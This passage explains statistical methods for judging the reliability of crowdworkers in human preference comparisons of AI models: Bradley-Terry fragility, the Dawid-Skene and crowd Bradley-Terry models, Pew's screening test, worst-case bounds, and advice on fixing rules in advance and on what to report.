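If two neighbouring models' Bradley-Terry scores differ by 0.02, the better one will win about 50.5% of their direct comparisons. By Lee's rule, detecting that lead would take about 105,000 judgements between the two. Comparisons with other models also help, but a typical paid study is far too small to rank the pair.

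A few votes can also decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's winner. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

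Those two votes mattered so much because the Bradley-Terry model gives more weight to surprising results. When a model's predicted chance of winning is 95%, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up. A careless click in an easy comparison can therefore distort the score more than one in a close comparison.

The result shows how little evidence separated the two versions of GPT-4. The two votes were found by searching for the worst case, and removing two at random would almost never change the winner. Nor were the two votes necessarily careless, since a person may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's reply.

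On MT-Bench, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to change the winner. They suggest that the benchmark's expert judges and carefully designed questions made the ranking more stable. MT-Bench also compared only six models, so there were fewer close rivals. Across the leaderboards they studied, rankings were more fragile when the models' scores were closer. Neither human votes nor LLM judges consistently produced more fragile rankings.

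## Excluding workers, weighting them and reporting the result

If removing two votes can change which model ranks first, so can a researcher's decision about which workers to exclude. After running checks like those described earlier, the researcher can remove the workers who failed some of them, or keep everyone and give less weight to workers whose answers seem unreliable.

### Dropping workers or weighting them

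Excluding workers is easy to explain, but it requires a cut-off, and workers rarely fall into two clear groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent each person's answers were in the PluriHarms dataset. Most people were more consistent than chance, but the scores varied continuously, with no separate clusters of good and bad annotators. Any cut-off will therefore exclude some workers who are much like others it keeps.

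Weighting workers avoids a cut-off, but it often gains little. Suppose 1,000 judgements compare two closely matched models. Careful workers made 800 of them, and the other 200 came from workers who guessed on half their pairs and judged the rest carefully. Each of those 200 carries about a quarter (0.5²) as much information about one model's lead over the other as a judgement from a careful worker. Excluding the less careful workers leaves 800 judgements, while ideal weighting gives the equivalent of 850 careful ones. Counting everyone equally gives the equivalent of 810, but shrinks the measured lead by a tenth.

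The figure of 850 assumes that the researcher knows how careful each worker was. In practice, the researcher has to estimate this from the workers' answers.

### Dawid-Skene: a table of errors for each worker

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. Its example is patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient.

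The method gives each worker a table of error rates, such as this made-up one for a fairly reliable worker in a preference study with ties.

| True answer | Worker chooses A | Worker chooses tie | Worker chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Tie | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| B is better | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Researchers know neither the true answers nor the tables, so they estimate them in alternating steps:

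1. Make a first guess at the true answer for each pair, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these guesses to fill in the worker's table, and work out how common each true answer is.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each true answer for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, a pair can count partly towards several rows. If A has an 80% chance of being the true answer, the pair counts as 0.8 of a pair in the "A is better" row. Repeating the steps never makes the fit to the data worse, but it can end at a solution that isn't the best one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to pairwise judgements with ties. It summarises each worker's reliability as the average of the three entries for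 correct answers, which is 70% in the table above.

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example of step 3 in which the method overturns a majority vote. The task had two possible answers, which can stand here for "A is better" and "B is better". A is the true answer for 20% of pairs and B for 80%.

| Worker | Chooses A when A is better | Chooses A when B is better | Choice on this pair |
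|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | A |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | A |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | B |

For each possible truth, the method multiplies how common it is by the chance of each worker's choice:

A is better: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

B is better: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that A is better is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three workers chose A. This is partly because B is usually the true answer. But even if A and B were equally common, the probability would be only 34%, because worker 3 is much more accurate than the others.

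A worker who clicks at random gives each answer at the same rate whatever the true answer is, so their choices don't affect the result. A worker who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the method can reverse their answers. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many workers are always wrong, the method cannot tell true answers from false ones.

### A Bradley-Terry model for crowds

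Dawid-Skene estimates an answer for each pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead estimate a score for each item being ranked, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, along with one reliability number, η, for each worker. Worker k reports the true order with probability η and its reverse otherwise. If p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

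P(worker k chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

Suppose p is 70%. A perfectly reliable worker (η = 1) chooses A 70% of the time, and one with η = 0.9 chooses A 66% of the time. A worker with η = 0.5 chooses A half the time whatever p is, so their judgements have no effect on the scores. A worker with η = 0 chooses A 30% of the time, and the model counts each of their votes as a vote for the other option.

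The fitting again alternates between estimating the scores and using them to estimate each worker's η. The researcher starts by assuming that every worker is perfectly reliable. If many workers may be unreliable, Chen and colleagues suggest setting the starting values from a few gold pairs instead.

They tested both starting points with 100 simulated workers making 4,000 judgements of 100 items. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

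| Average η | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd version, starting from η = 1 | Crowd version, starting from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When average reliability was 0.50, it still varied from worker to worker, so the crowd version could use the good workers' answers and reverse the bad workers' answers. When the average was 0.33, most workers were wrong more often than right. Assuming that everyone was reliable then produced a nearly reversed ranking, and starting from gold pairs corrected it.

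The gain was much smaller with real people. On CrowdFlower, 624 workers made 12,728 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of 491 documents with known reading levels. The crowd version put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Most of these workers were fairly reliable, so there was little to correct. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores put only 67.0% in the right order.

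### Why both methods treat unusual taste as error

Both methods assume that each comparison has a true answer, and they lower their estimate of a worker's reliability when the worker departs from it. That assumption suits reading levels, which have a right order, but preferences often have no right order. Huang, Zong and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a way of combining conflicting opinions and need not be objectively correct. But the calculation is the same either way, so a worker who consistently likes something most people dislike will look unreliable.

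In the crowd version of Bradley-Terry, this can turn real disagreement into apparent unanimity. Suppose 60 workers always prefer model A and 40 always prefer model B, so A's win rate is 60%. Crowd Bradley-Terry fits these answers perfectly by giving the 60 workers an η of 1 and the other 40 an η of 0. It then reverses the 40 workers' votes, and A's estimated chance of winning approaches 100%. Setting a minimum η of 0.5 wouldn't help, because the 40 workers' votes would then be ignored instead of reversed.

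The same thing happens when each worker makes only one judgement, as most did in HUMAINE. The best-fitting η is 1 for everyone who voted for the leading model and 0 for everyone else, so even a 51% majority would become a near-certain win. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from an assumption about how reliable workers usually are, so a single vote can't move the estimate far. But if someone with unusual taste makes many judgements, the evidence that they are "unreliable" still builds up.

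In HUMAINE's UK data, Petrova and colleagues found that Magistral Medium ranked second among people aged 18–34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A method that assumes one true ranking would have to treat part of this difference as error, and would probably favour whichever age group had more workers in the study. HUMAINE's own model avoids this by adjusting the scores for age, ethnicity and politics. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) also allows for structured differences in taste, and for differences in how sharply judges distinguish between models.

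The choice of method therefore depends on what workers are asked to judge. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement that comes from the task itself. Dawid-Skene is a reasonable choice when workers are deciding which reply gives the correct train time, but when they are deciding which model they would rather talk to, it will remove some of what the study set out to measure.

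Researchers should also avoid calculating a win rate from one estimated answer per pair, because this can exaggerate a preference. If 60% of people prefer A's reply in every pair, a majority vote among five workers will favour A in about 68% of pairs. Neither method was designed for workers who copy the same chatbot. Zhang and colleagues address that problem by grouping pairs according to an LLM's answer.

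For most preference studies, the safer main analysis is to remove workers who fail clear checks and count everyone else equally. A reliability model can serve as a second analysis. If it gives a very different result, the researcher should find out whether the workers it gives less weight were careless or had different tastes.

### Using models of known quality

Researchers can also judge reliability from comparisons between a strong model and a weak one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes this for ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers to their question and click the one they prefer. The company can't insert gold pairs because users write their own questions, but it can take the two answers from models of different quality. Attentive users should then choose the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random.

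If attentive people prefer the stronger model at a rate μ, and a user's attentiveness is a, from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for full attention, then

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + a(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 90%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 90% of the time, and a user who is attentive half the time chooses it 70% of the time. The method uses only each user's overall rate, so it doesn't need comparisons where the right answer is certain.

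The company has to estimate μ, the rate at which attentive users choose the stronger model, from another source, because it can't separate μ from attentiveness using clicks alone. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when μ is 60%, or barely attentive (a = 0.2) when μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few tens of examples. They mostly assume that μ is the same for everyone, so an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

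The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They used a program that scores replies in place of attentive human judgement, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real people. They trained a model on the users' choices, then measured how often its replies beat those of the same model before training. The table shows the results of training on all the data and of training without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive.

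| Rate at which attentive users prefer the stronger model | Trained on all users | Trained on the filtered users |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% |

When the two answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and inattentive users both chose each side half the time. Filtering by the simulated users' true attentiveness would have raised the result to 67%.

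Researchers shouldn't filter workers by their answers to the comparison the study is meant to measure. Removing workers for choosing model A too rarely would raise A's win rate whether or not A was better. Researchers could instead have each worker judge extra pairs from two other models whose difference in quality is well established, and use those results only to decide whose judgements to keep. The extra pairs make the study longer, and a worker who has a chatbot choose will probably still pass.

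### Pew's test of three screening methods

Removing suspicious respondents can also make data worse. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested three screening methods. In November 2024, 11,114 American adults took a survey through an online marketplace that anyone could join. They were paid for quick answers, much as crowdworkers are for comparing AI models, but the survey was about politics.

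Pew let everyone finish, then worked out whom each method would have removed:

- Four *trap questions* had a true answer of "no" for practically everyone. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. Answering "yes" to any of the four counted as a failure.
- CloudResearch's *commercial screening system*, Sentry, asked a few questions before the survey and checked each person's device and location. Most people who failed had given a poor written answer.
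- *Voter-file matching* looked for respondents in a national database of registered voters, using their name, address, age and sex. It removed anyone without a match, including people who declined to give their details.

Pew then measured the quality of the remaining answers. The order-effects column shows the average number of percentage points an answer gained by appearing first instead of last.

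| Screening method | Respondents kept | Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave a problematic written answer | Order effect | Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% | 12% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% | 7% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Commercial screening | 5,745 | 2% | 5% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Voter-file matching | 3,977 | 12% | about 12% | 9 points | 7 points |

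Trap questions and commercial screening both improved the data. The fall in "yes" answers is weak evidence that the trap questions worked, because they remove people for saying "yes". The smaller order effect is better evidence, since neither method selected people by the order in which they saw the answers. The trap questions reduced the order effect while keeping about 3,400 more respondents than commercial screening did, which suggests that commercial screening removed many people who were answering properly.

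Voter-file matching increased error because it mostly removed good respondents. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and 3% of those who declined said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Many careful people evidently valued their privacy. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched, possibly someone else's. The method also removed people who weren't registered to vote.

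Preference studies could make the same mistake by excluding workers who refuse a video call or screen recording, or whose privacy software blocks the keystroke log. None of these shows that a worker judged carelessly. Researchers can test an exclusion rule as Pew did, using a measure of quality that the rule doesn't use. For example, if the study randomises which response appears on the left, a rule that reduces the lean towards left-hand responses is probably removing careless workers, while a rule that increases it may be removing careful ones.

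### When removing bad answers moves the result away from the truth

Trump won the election by about two points, so all three methods moved the estimate of the vote further from the truth. Mercer's explanation is that Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents. Bogus respondents had partly hidden this by saying they had voted for Trump, probably because he had won. Those who said "yes" to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points, even though the survey randomised the order of the candidates. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Biden, who had won.

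Two errors can cancel in a preference study too. Careless workers might favour a wordy model while the sample contains too many young people, who prefer the other model. Removing the careless workers would then leave the result biased towards the other model. The solution is to correct the sample as well, rather than put the careless answers back.

Screening can also change who is in the sample. The trap questions flagged self-identified Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than white respondents. Mercer cautions that bogus respondents often claim to belong to groups that researchers want to recruit, so this gap doesn't mean Hispanic people are poor respondents. After each screen, Pew reweighted the remaining sample to match the US population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and ethnicity. A preference study should at least reweight by age, which affected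 HUMAINE's rankings most.

### How much the suspect judgements could matter

Sometimes researchers know roughly how many judgements are suspect but not which ones. They can still calculate the highest and lowest possible win rates among the rest.

Suppose model A wins 550 of 1,000 judgements, and 50 of the 1,000 are suspect. If all 50 favoured A, then A won 500 of the other 950, or 52.6%. If all 50 favoured B, A won 550 of the other 950, or 57.9%. For an observed win rate p and a suspect share s, the limits are

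lowest = (p − s) / (1 − s)

highest = p / (1 − s)

In this example, A leads among the other workers even in the worst case. For a win rate of p, the lead could disappear only if the suspect share reached 2p − 1, which is 10% when p is 55% and 2% when p is 51%. The calculation doesn't depend on which model careless workers or chatbots prefer, so it is especially useful when researchers can only estimate how many workers had LLM help.

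The range doesn't include sampling error. With 950 judgements, the margin of error around 52.6% is about three points, so in the worst case A may have no lead. The range also covers only the other workers. If all 1,000 judgements had been careful, A's win rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 60%.

The worst case is harder to find with many models because each vote affects several scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues, who found the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, use an approximation to pick out the most influential votes, then remove them and refit the scores. This took under three minutes for about 50,000 votes on a personal computer. Any ranking change the method finds is certain, but it can miss sets of votes that would change the ranking. Researchers can also use the method to choose which votes to inspect by hand.

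### Why to fix the rules before seeing the results

In Pew's test, Harris's lead was 0, 3, 6 or 7 points depending on the screening method. A pollster could have defended any of these methods, so one who saw the results first could have picked the method that gave the most convenient result.

The same freedom can decide a close comparison between models. Suppose A wins 520 of 1,000 judgements, which is not significantly more than half. One exclusion rule removes 50 judgements, of which 37 favoured B. A's win rate rises to 53.4%, and the lead becomes statistically significant. Another reasonable rule removes 50 judgements, of which 37 favoured A, and the win rate falls to 50.8%. Researchers may choose the first rule without being dishonest, because they stop looking for problems once the result seems right.

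Before collecting the main data, researchers should write down each check, its threshold, and whether failing it removes one judgement or all of that worker's judgements. A rule such as "We will exclude workers who get fewer than eight of ten gold pairs right" is specific enough, whereas "We will exclude low-quality responses" leaves too much open. A pilot study with separate workers can show whether a threshold removes too many careful people. If some cases need human review, the reviewer shouldn't know which model each worker chose.

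Unexpected problems will still occur, such as 30 workers all submitting the same sentence. Researchers can exclude these workers in an additional analysis, as long as they say that they added this exclusion rule later and also give the result under the original rules.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a published win rate:

- the platform, dates, countries and any approval filter
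- the pay, any bonus and the median session length
- the exact instruction about AI use, including which tools the study allowed and whether it blocked copying
- every check and threshold, when the researchers chose them, and how many workers and judgements failed each
- the number of workers, comparisons and judgements
- the win rate before and after exclusions, and the worst-case range if some judgements remain suspect
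- the rule for counting ties, and the tie rate for each question
- intervals that allow for repeated judgements by one worker

The platform and dates matter because LLM use differs greatly between platforms and may change as models improve. Readers can use failure counts to estimate how many guessers passed.

The number of judgements can overstate how much information a study collected, because five answers about one conversation provide less information than answers about five separate conversations. HUMAINE collected 119,890 judgements from about 24,000 comparisons by asking participants five questions about each one. Some people also took part more than once.

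Researchers can allow for repeated judgements from the same worker with clustered standard errors or with the bootstrap, which Passonneau and Carpenter describe in its basic form. To use it here, the researcher draws a random sample of workers, allowing the same worker to appear more than once, and recalculates the win rate from all of their judgements. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the win rate would vary with a different group of workers. If the analysis weights workers by reliability, the researcher has to re-estimate the weights each time, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

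A single win rate can also hide a divided group. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* recommends describing the distribution of preferences when agreement is close to chance, because the majority may depend on who took part. If each worker judged enough pairs, a chart of how often each one chose A would show whether most workers slightly preferred A or two groups strongly disagreed.

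Researchers can also publish the judgements, with anonymous worker numbers and a column showing which checks each worker failed. Others can then apply a different exclusion rule and see whether the winner changes. Publishing the conversations requires more care, since workers may have typed personal details into them.
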